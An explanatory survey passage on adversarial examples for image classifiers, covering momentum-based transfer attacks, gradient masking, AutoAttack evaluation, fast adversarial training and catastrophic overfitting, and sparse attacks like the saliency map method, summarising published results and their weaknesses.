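More steps help against the network whose gradients the attacker uses, but they can hurt against a different one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made adversarial examples on one ImageNet classifier and tried them on others. All the images were ones that the classifiers had labelled correctly beforehand, ε was 16, and the iterated attacks took ten steps. These are the success rates for examples made on Inception v3:

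| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterated | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterated with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues explain the first two rows by comparing an attack to training. A one-step example "underfits" the source classifier because its linear estimate is too crude, while an iterated example "overfits" it. Classifiers trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small irregular regions of its own. Following the source's gradient at every step can move the image into one of these regions, where it fools only the source. Consistent with this explanation, plain iterated examples fooled the other classifiers less and less often as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

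Kurakin and colleagues got a similar result when they printed adversarial examples, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. Wiyatno and colleagues report that the one-step examples survived this process best and the iterated ones aimed at the least likely label survived it worst. Changes finely tuned to one network and to exact pixel values are presumably easier to destroy.

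One-step examples do not always transfer better than iterated ones. Among the twelve pairings of the four normally trained ImageNet classifiers that Dong and colleagues used, iterated examples transferred better in two. They also transferred clearly better in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, where one-step examples made on one normally trained standard network left another with 32.9% accuracy and seven-step PGD examples left it with 6.6%. Unlike the ImageNet classifiers, those two networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights, so an example that overfits one may well fool the other too.

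Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, so that a single unusual gradient does not turn the attack aside. At each step Dong and colleagues update the total $g$ and then move the image by its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = μg_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + α \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the running total of past gradients carries over to each step. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives them all the same weight. Suppose the normalised gradient for two pixels is (0.6, 0.4) at the first step and (0.7, −0.3) at the second. Without momentum, the attack would darken the second pixel at the second step, undoing its first change. With μ = 1, the total is (1.3, 0.1), so the attack keeps brightening both pixels. Transfer was best with μ at about 1. At exactly 1, the total is the sum of all the normalised gradients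 so far.

Momentum roughly doubled the transfer rate in most pairings and adds no forward or backward passes. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made successive changes point in more similar directions, which supports their idea that it carries the image past the irregular regions. But they also note that steadier directions make the total change larger in the L2 norm, which alone may improve transfer. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

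An attacker can also use several source classifiers at once by averaging their raw scores before computing the loss. With three sources and momentum, the examples fooled a held-out Inception v3 in 87.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% without momentum and 45.7% with a single step. Classifiers trained to resist transferred examples were fooled less often, but examples made on six other classifiers still fooled one of these resistant classifiers 40.3% of the time. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference with this approach. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) extends the method by summing gradients from several points near the current image at every step, which multiplies the computation by the number of points.

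### Gradient masking

PGD needs an informative gradient. Suppose the loss around an image has a low hill at $d = -0.05$, a shallow dip at $d = 0.05$, and a steep rise from there to $d = 1$. At $d = 0$ the slope points towards the hill. A one-step attacker with a budget of 1 moves to $d = -1$, where the loss is low, while an attacker taking small steps stops near the top of the hill. Both fail even though the image at $d = 1$ would have fooled the model, a problem called gradient masking. In one dimension, a random start has nearly an even chance of landing beyond the dip, but a network with such ripples in thousands of dimensions can trap an attack almost wherever it starts.

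In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The table gives the accuracy left after the new attacks. The datasets and perturbation budgets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

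| Defence | How it works | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered images by their distances to other inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
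| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's scale and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the image towards what a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one that a generator can produce | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on multi-step examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds multi-step examples from an earlier network to one-step training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

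Athalye and colleagues count the first six defenses as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not show that either form of adversarial training was less robust than claimed, though the claim for the cascade method was modest.

They found that the defences disrupted gradients in three ways, each needing a different workaround. Thermometer encoding shatters gradients. With ten levels, it encodes both 0.66 and 0.67 as 1111110000. Because small changes to the input usually leave the encoding unchanged, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attackers used the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under an earlier attack.

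Random defences give a different gradient each time, so a single gradient is a poor estimate of the average. Averaging ten gradients was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of random resizing from 32.8% to zero with an attack over many random settings, which its designers had dismissed as computationally impossible.

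Defences that run a long optimisation before classifying behave like extremely deep networks, whose gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy and described its defence as too hard to differentiate through. An attack that skipped the defence in the backward pass reduced accuracy to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a test may have run into masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one, which suggests that the iterated attack has got stuck.
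- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could replace the image altogether.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The thermometer encoding paper had already reported one of these signs. With adversarial training added, its network kept 80% accuracy under the paper's own white-box attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues then reduced the accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They caution that the list of signs may miss some cases, and ask designers to test the finished defence with an adaptive attack, built with full knowledge of how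 the defence works.

### AutoAttack

Many designers tried to follow such advice and still overestimated their defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the need to tune an attack for every new defence, and identifies PGD's fixed step size and usual loss function as two weak points.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the previous review left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. For the attacker who was alternating between $d = 0.25$ and $d = 0.5$, only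 half of the steps raise the loss, so the rule would send the attacker back to 0.5 with a step of 0.125. The next step lands at 0.375, where the loss is 0.797 out of a possible 0.8. This calculation leaves out momentum, for which Auto-PGD adds a quarter of the previous move.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. It fails when a network is extremely confident. If the raw scores for three classes are 1,000, 800 and 300, the computer rounds the probability of the top class to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. Dividing all three scores by 100 changes no label, but it restores the gradient. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR:

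$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 8 and 3, the value is −2/7, and multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change it.

The new loss seems to matter more than the automatic step size. The best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% across 43 models. Automatic steps reduced this to 54.00%, and automatic steps with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%.

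AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The first is a single run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. The second is Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, run once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also for nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries. Each gradient-based run takes 100 iterations, so an image that withstands all four attacks requires 1,000 forward and backward passes for Auto-PGD, 900 iterations of FAB and 5,000 forward passes for Square Attack. Croce and Hein describe this as close to the average budget in the papers whose defences they tested.

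They ran it with the same settings on 49 non-random models from published defences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradients per image.

No single component would have been enough. The results illustrate this for two networks by Mądry et al. and for CIFAR-10 networks by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

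| Network | Unaltered | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |
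| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

An attack that takes 100 well-chosen steps on the wrong loss makes Pang's network look almost perfectly robust when it is not robust at all. On Xiao's network, random search beats every gradient attack, which is a warning sign of masking. Mądry's MNIST network shows a milder form of the same sign. When Mądry and colleagues inspected an MNIST network trained in this way, they found that its first layer had learned to set every pixel below some threshold to zero. The derivative for such a pixel is also zero, which gives a gradient attack no direction in which to change it, but a random search may still push it over the threshold. This probably explains the two-point gap, but the network is still robust.

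*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack a common standard. Its public leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the same budget used in Mądry and colleagues' table. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reported leading scores of around 60% of the baseline and described the benchmark as quite challenging.

If a test is fixed, designers may build defences that resist it and little else. The organisers of *RobustBench* therefore welcome results from adaptive attacks, especially on models that AutoAttack flags as possibly overrated, and the leaderboard lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack score. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) criticises AutoAttack's hand-picked set of four attacks and instead uses a program to assemble the combination,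 aiming for a high success rate in few steps.

*VanillaBench* (2026) makes a separate criticism, that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy each defence gave up. Mądry and colleagues' table allows this comparison, with 95.2% for the undefended wide network and 87.3% for the defended one. VanillaBench adds undefended networks to the comparison. The newest robust models come closer to them than early ones did, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

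## Training classifiers on one-step attacks

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because the attack runs inside the training loop. For each batch of images, a K-step attack needs K forward and backward passes, and updating the weights on the resulting examples takes one more of each, for a total of K + 1. Training on one-step examples takes two passes in each direction per batch, and ordinary training takes one. With K = 7, as in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, going through 50,000 images a hundred times takes 40 million passes in each direction, counting each image separately, compared with 10 million for one-step training and 5 million for ordinary training.

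Fast adversarial training refers to methods that aim for the robustness of PGD training with little more compute than one-step training. The obstacle is that networks trained on plain one-step examples lost all their accuracy under PGD in Mądry and colleagues' table.

### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes training an Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet with half the images in every batch of 32 replaced by one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely label. At ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the trained network classified 74.5% of such examples correctly, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. Against an iterated version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network.

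When Kurakin and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method instead, the trained network did better on altered images than on unaltered ones, an effect they named label leaking. Mądry and colleagues later saw it on CIFAR-10. The attacker uses the true label to choose the direction of the change, so the change in effect encodes the label. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attacker uses the true label but wrongly when the attacker does not. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused.

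Their remedy is to give the attack the label that the network predicts. In their experiments, label leaking then disappeared, as it did with iterated attacks, whose changes are more varied. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), however, reports label leaking even without true labels. It suggests that the trained network's loss surface has bent, so that a step up the gradient lowers the loss, as the full sign step did on the loss $δ - 15δ^2$.

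Changing the label makes the test less misleading but does not make the network more robust. The ImageNet network that scored 3.0% had trained only on adversarial examples made without the true label.

### A random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got one-step training to work by changing where the step begins. They took the idea from "free" adversarial training, a method by Ali Shafahi and co-workers. Free training trains on each batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the images and the weights. It also starts each new batch from the change left by the previous one. Wong and colleagues suspected that the method's robustness came mainly from starting away from the original image. So they gave every pixel a random change between −ε and ε, took one sign step of size α, clipped the total change to the budget and trained on the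 resulting image.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps from each of 10 random starts, and all six runs used the same techniques to speed up training.

| Training attack | Step size | Unaltered | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | ε | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step from a random start | ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
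| One step from a random start | 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step from a random start | 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", each batch used 8 times | ε | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A step of 2ε fails because it puts the examples back at the corners of the permitted cube, as they are without a random start, and the network learns to resist only those. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, a pixel with a positive gradient ends at the limit of 8 if its random starting change is above zero, and between 0 and 8 if it is below. The average final change is 6, so the attack is weaker but more varied than one that always reaches the limit. With a step of 10, five-eighths of such pixels reach the limit, and with a step of 16 they all do, wherever they started.

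Wong and colleagues reported 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 6 minutes of training, where earlier work with PGD had taken 80 hours. On ImageNet, at ε = 2/255, they reached 43% in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training. Much of the speed-up comes from general methods unrelated to the attack, such as cyclic learning rates and lower-precision arithmetic, which also cut PGD training to 69 minutes. They describe their method as just as effective as PGD training, and it matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published. But PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points more robust, though it took between five and six times as long.

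The network trained without a random start developed robustness and then lost it during training, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. When they stopped its training early, it had 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

### One collapse, batch by batch

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines such a failure closely in ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain one-step examples at ε = 8/255. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

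Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% between two consecutive measurements. The network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so nothing in the training loop looked wrong.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, ten-step accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. He also measured the cosine of the angle between the training attack's direction and the one PGD found, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same 100 batches. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 coordinates also have a cosine near zero, so by this measure the training attack had become no better than a random guess.

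After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with an attack of three steps of 2/255 was 86%. This is gradient masking, and anyone monitoring the run with only that shorter attack would have seen apparent robustness improve while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

Of the images that the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median. These tended to be the images on which the correct class had led by the smallest margin. Images failed in a similar order on a second, independently trained network.

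It is unclear how far in advance a collapse can be detected. In runs that Pan measured every 50 batches, the smoothed cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. But smoothing can make a sudden fall look gradual, and in the run with less frequent checkpoints, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint before robustness dropped. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked a related quantity, the cosine between the gradients before and after the attack's step. In their example, it began to fall only about 50 batches before one-step and multi-step accuracy visibly diverged.

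### Why robustness collapses

A one-step attack is only strong if the gradient at the start of the step still holds at its end. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion (2020) proposed keeping the loss close to linear within the budget by rewarding a high value of

$$\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+η)\right),$$

where η is a random change, as You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) at the image and (−1, −1, 2) a short way off. The cosine is then zero, so the first gradient is a poor guide to what happens at the second point. Both Pan and Teymourian and colleagues found that such cosines fall at or before the collapse, which supports the link with linearity. It leaves open why training bends the loss surface in the first place.

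One possible answer is that the network only has to resist the attack at the point where the step ends. Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and tested it with one-step changes of other sizes. Its accuracy was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though the smaller change lies in the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had found in 2016 that networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that value, so they drew a random ε for each training image.

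Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, for which the attack lowered the loss instead of raising it, like the full step on $δ - 15δ^2$. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. In Lin's experiments at ε = 16/255, random-start training collapsed in the ninth epoch, and suppressing the abnormal examples prevented the collapse. However, when Teymourian and colleagues tracked several measures through one collapse, the share of abnormal examples changed later than the gradient cosine did. In that run, at least, abnormal examples seem more likely to have sped up the collapse than to have started it.

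*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the model later gives a chosen answer for any image containing it. According to the paper, the one-step attack adds a faint pattern typical of each class, and the collapsed network relies on that pattern to classify altered images. This amounts to an extreme form of label leaking.

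To test the idea, they kept a running average of the attack's sign pattern for each class and added a loss term that pushes new patterns away from that average. With this term, random-start training at ε = 16/255 ended with 21.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.0% without it. Fine-tuning on unaltered images for one epoch, a standard treatment for backdoors, also ended the collapse, although they warn that the collapse tends to come back.

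Their evidence for the trigger itself is weaker. In their plots, the attack patterns separate by class in the healthy network and overlap in the collapsed one, the opposite of what we would expect if each class had a strong trigger. They conclude that a separate pathway now dominates the gradients, and they concede that class patterns contribute little for one of their two training methods. The extra term may simply make the changes more varied, as a random start does.

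Pan looks at the weights instead. Like many training programs, his keeps a running average of them. After each batch, the new average is 0.9995 times the old one plus 0.0005 times the current weights, so a hundred batches of collapsed weights make up only about 5% of it. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. Pan then tested weights along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the one-step attack at each point. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value on the lines that ended at collapsed weights. Because the training loss is so flat along these lines, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

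This explains the collapse itself less well than the failure to recover from it. The training loss depends on the one-step attack, so once that attack stops working, the loss doesn't reflect the lost robustness. Pan's mathematical argument is informal, as he says, and assumes that the weights wander without a persistent bias. He finds that this assumption fails for plain one-step training, where he took most of these measurements.

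Pan also differs from Zhao and colleagues on where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights, and suspect that these make up the harmful pathway. Penalising large weights kept all three runs stable on each of two training methods. Pan found that the change was spread widely. When he restored only the groups of weights that had changed most, ten-step accuracy rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, far short of the 40.9% before the collapse. Both findings could be right, because the largest weights need not be the ones that changed most.

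### Four remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment adds a term to the training objective that increases the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an input and at a randomly perturbed copy of it. This directly encourages the local linearity that one-step attacks rely on, but it requires extra gradient computations for every batch. It can also fail at larger perturbation budgets. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at ε = 16/255, all three runs with gradient alignment collapsed.

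N-FGSM starts from more random noise, which can fall outside the budget, and does not clip the result back. The network therefore trains on more varied changes, some larger than ε, without extra passes.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack can step before the loss turns down. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the step and $g'$ the gradient at its end. The backward pass that updates the weights can supply $g'$ at almost no extra cost. The ratio of the two slopes along the step and the resulting step size are

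$$v = \frac{\text{sign}(g) \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad α^* = \frac{α_0}{1 - v}.$$

If the loss is linear, the slopes are equal and $v$ is 1, so the method uses its maximum step of 2ε. For the loss $δ - 15δ^2$, the slope is 1 at the start and 0.4 after a trial step of 0.02. That gives $α^*$ = 0.02/0.6, or 0.033, which is where this loss peaks. In training, $α_0$ stays fixed at 0.02 and $v$ is an average over earlier batches. The method then picks a random step size between 0 and $α^*$ for each pixel to prevent epsilon overfitting.

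Pan lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. After every epoch he measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, and if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, he replaces the weights with their running average. In healthy runs accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while the first bad epoch of a collapse always lowered it by at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, when the average already included some damaged weights, and it finished with 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%.

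The reset works only if the average is still robust. With plain one-step training, the average eventually loses its robustness too, and Pan could not restore it. He therefore combines the reset with a stronger training method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and altered images and needs three forward passes per batch.

### Accuracy and cost on equal terms

Papers on these methods use different networks, schedules and data, which makes their headline figures hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, re-implemented more than twenty methods and trained each one three times under the same conditions. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet18 at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign:

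| Method | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 |
| Random start | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 |
| N-FGSM with Lin's penalty on abnormal examples | 77.7% | 47.4 ± 0.2% | 31 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 116 |
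| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training. Pan co-authored LIET and several other methods in the benchmark, so the ranking is not fully independent.

Plain one-step training does far better here than in Pan's account of the collapse, because the benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. The results therefore reflect what a careful user could get from a run. Even so, results with the random start vary widely from run to run. Gradient alignment takes almost three times as long as N-FGSM and scores 0.2 points higher, which is less than the spread between runs.

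Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. In the benchmark, the one-step methods clearly surpass PGD without weight averaging, but they use weight averaging themselves, which alone adds 6 points to PGD. The fairer comparison is with PGD with weight averaging (the last row). LIET and NuAT come within half a point of it in well under half the time.

Pan later ran his own method under the benchmark's protocol and reported 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over four runs, none of which collapsed. This is level with PGD and weight averaging, and each run took about 63 minutes instead of two hours. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. But the reset was needed in only one of the four runs that included it, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

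A method that does well on CIFAR-10 may do poorly on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaging and 26.6% for LIET. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, NuAT fell to 10.2%, while LIET reached 19.9%, slightly above PGD's 19.8%. Training with gradient alignment took ten hours on Tiny-ImageNet, two more than PGD, so it was no longer a fast method. Memory can also be a limit. FGSM-PGI, which stores earlier changes to use as starting points, was almost as robust as LIET on Tiny-ImageNet but needed 18.6 GB of memory, four times as much.

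The benchmark does not include SORA, so the evidence for it comes from Teymourian and colleagues' own experiments. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, they report 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. They found no settings for the older methods that worked well on PathMNIST without lowering their accuracy on other datasets. Without the adaptive step size, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, the step size hardly adapted, staying at its maximum after the first few batches.

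## Saliency maps and HotFlip: using gradients to choose a few changes

The sign-step attacks change almost every pixel by a small amount. An attacker can instead change only a few pixels, each by any amount. The usual measure of such a change is the L0 norm, which counts the changed coordinates regardless of how much each one changed. Changing the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (1.00, 0.20, 0.80) has an L0 norm of 1 but an L∞ norm of 0.50.

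Some inputs, such as the characters in a text, can't change slightly, so it makes more sense to limit the number of changes than their size. The attacker then has to choose which coordinates to change. There are more than $10^{56}$ ways to pick 32 pixels from the 784 in an MNIST digit, so attackers use derivatives to narrow the choice.

### The saliency map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) starts from the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class's score with respect to every pixel. For an MNIST digit with ten possible labels, the table has 7,840 entries. Unlike the gradient of the loss, which has one number per pixel, the Jacobian shows separately how brightening a pixel would affect the score for "3" and the score for "8".

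Suppose the attacker wants the label $t$. For pixel $i$, let $α_i$ be the derivative of the target's score and $β_i$ the sum of the derivatives of all the other scores:

$$α_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad β_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The pixel's saliency is $α_i|β_i|$ if $α_i$ is positive and $β_i$ is negative, and zero otherwise. A pixel with α = 3 and β = −2 has a saliency of 6. A pixel with α = 10 and β = 1 has a saliency of zero, because brightening it would also raise the other scores overall.

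Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs of pixels and adds their derivatives first. In an example by Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each has a saliency of zero on its own. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a saliency of about 26.6. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
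2. Score every pair of pixels that the attack has not yet changed.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to full brightness.
4. Repeat until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

Papernot and colleagues describe this as a best-first search without backtracking. A pixel that turns out not to help stays white.

The attack was tested on LeNet, an early convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST digits and all nine wrong labels for each. When it could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, or 112, it produced the target label in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. The hardest labels to produce were 1 and 7, perhaps because brightening pixels can only add to a digit's strokes,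 which makes it hard to turn a thicker digit into a thin one.

The paper claims that people cannot perceive the changes, but its experiment tested whether they could still identify the digits. Participants recruited online read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of altered ones when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels. Above that threshold, the figure fell to 71%. Participants may well have noticed the white specks even when they read the digit correctly.

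### The cost of scoring pairs

An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the image size. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) calls this the method's key disadvantage and offers a faster approximation with comparable accuracy. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the size Inception v3 uses for ImageNet, has 268,203 coordinates, so it has about 36 billion pairs to score at every step.

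In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner could not run the saliency map attack on ImageNet for this reason. When they scored single coordinates instead, its success rate fell sharply, so they recorded it as always failing there. Their own L0 attack starts by allowing changes to every pixel and gradually reduces the set it may change. After finding an adversarial example, it freezes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and searches again, repeating this until the search fails. On MNIST it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of the saliency map attack. On ImageNet it always succeeded, with an average of 410 changes.

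Both attacks are greedy because Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack never unfreezes a pixel and the saliency map attack never changes a pixel back once it is white. But the L0 attack bases each decision on a complete adversarial example, while the saliency map attack uses derivatives at an image that may still be far from being classified as the target label. The L0 attack's decisions are better but take more computation, and it was 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's optimised version of the saliency map attack.

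Researchers have since developed many other attacks that change few pixels. *σ-zero* (2024) compares a gradient-based attack with 11 others. One of the 11, Sparse-RS, uses only forward passes, so it gets 2,000 steps for every 1,000 steps of a gradient attack.

### A defence that misled the saliency map

Papernot's group also proposed a defence, defensive distillation. According to *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), it reduced the success rate of such attacks on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of the original labels. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities, but the second network skips this division when it is in use.

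In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed why the attack failed. To compensate for the division, the network learns raw scores about $T$ times as large. With $T$ = 100, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The saliency map treats every change in a raw score as equally important. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's score by 10 and another class's score from −40 to −20. If the other scores stay the same, β is positive and the attack rejects the pixel, even though the other class's probability is still practically zero. Larger scores make such mistakes worse. Using probabilities instead of raw scores doesn't help by itself, because the gradient vanishes when scores are this large, as it did with cross-entropy in Croce and Hein's tests.

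Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again and then took derivatives of the probabilities. They also replaced the product of α and |β| with the difference α − β. Because the probabilities sum to 1, β equals −α, so the new rule picks the pixel that most increases the target's probability. On this distilled MNIST network, the attack worked as well with single pixels as with pairs. It succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network more robust.

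### HotFlip's swap formula

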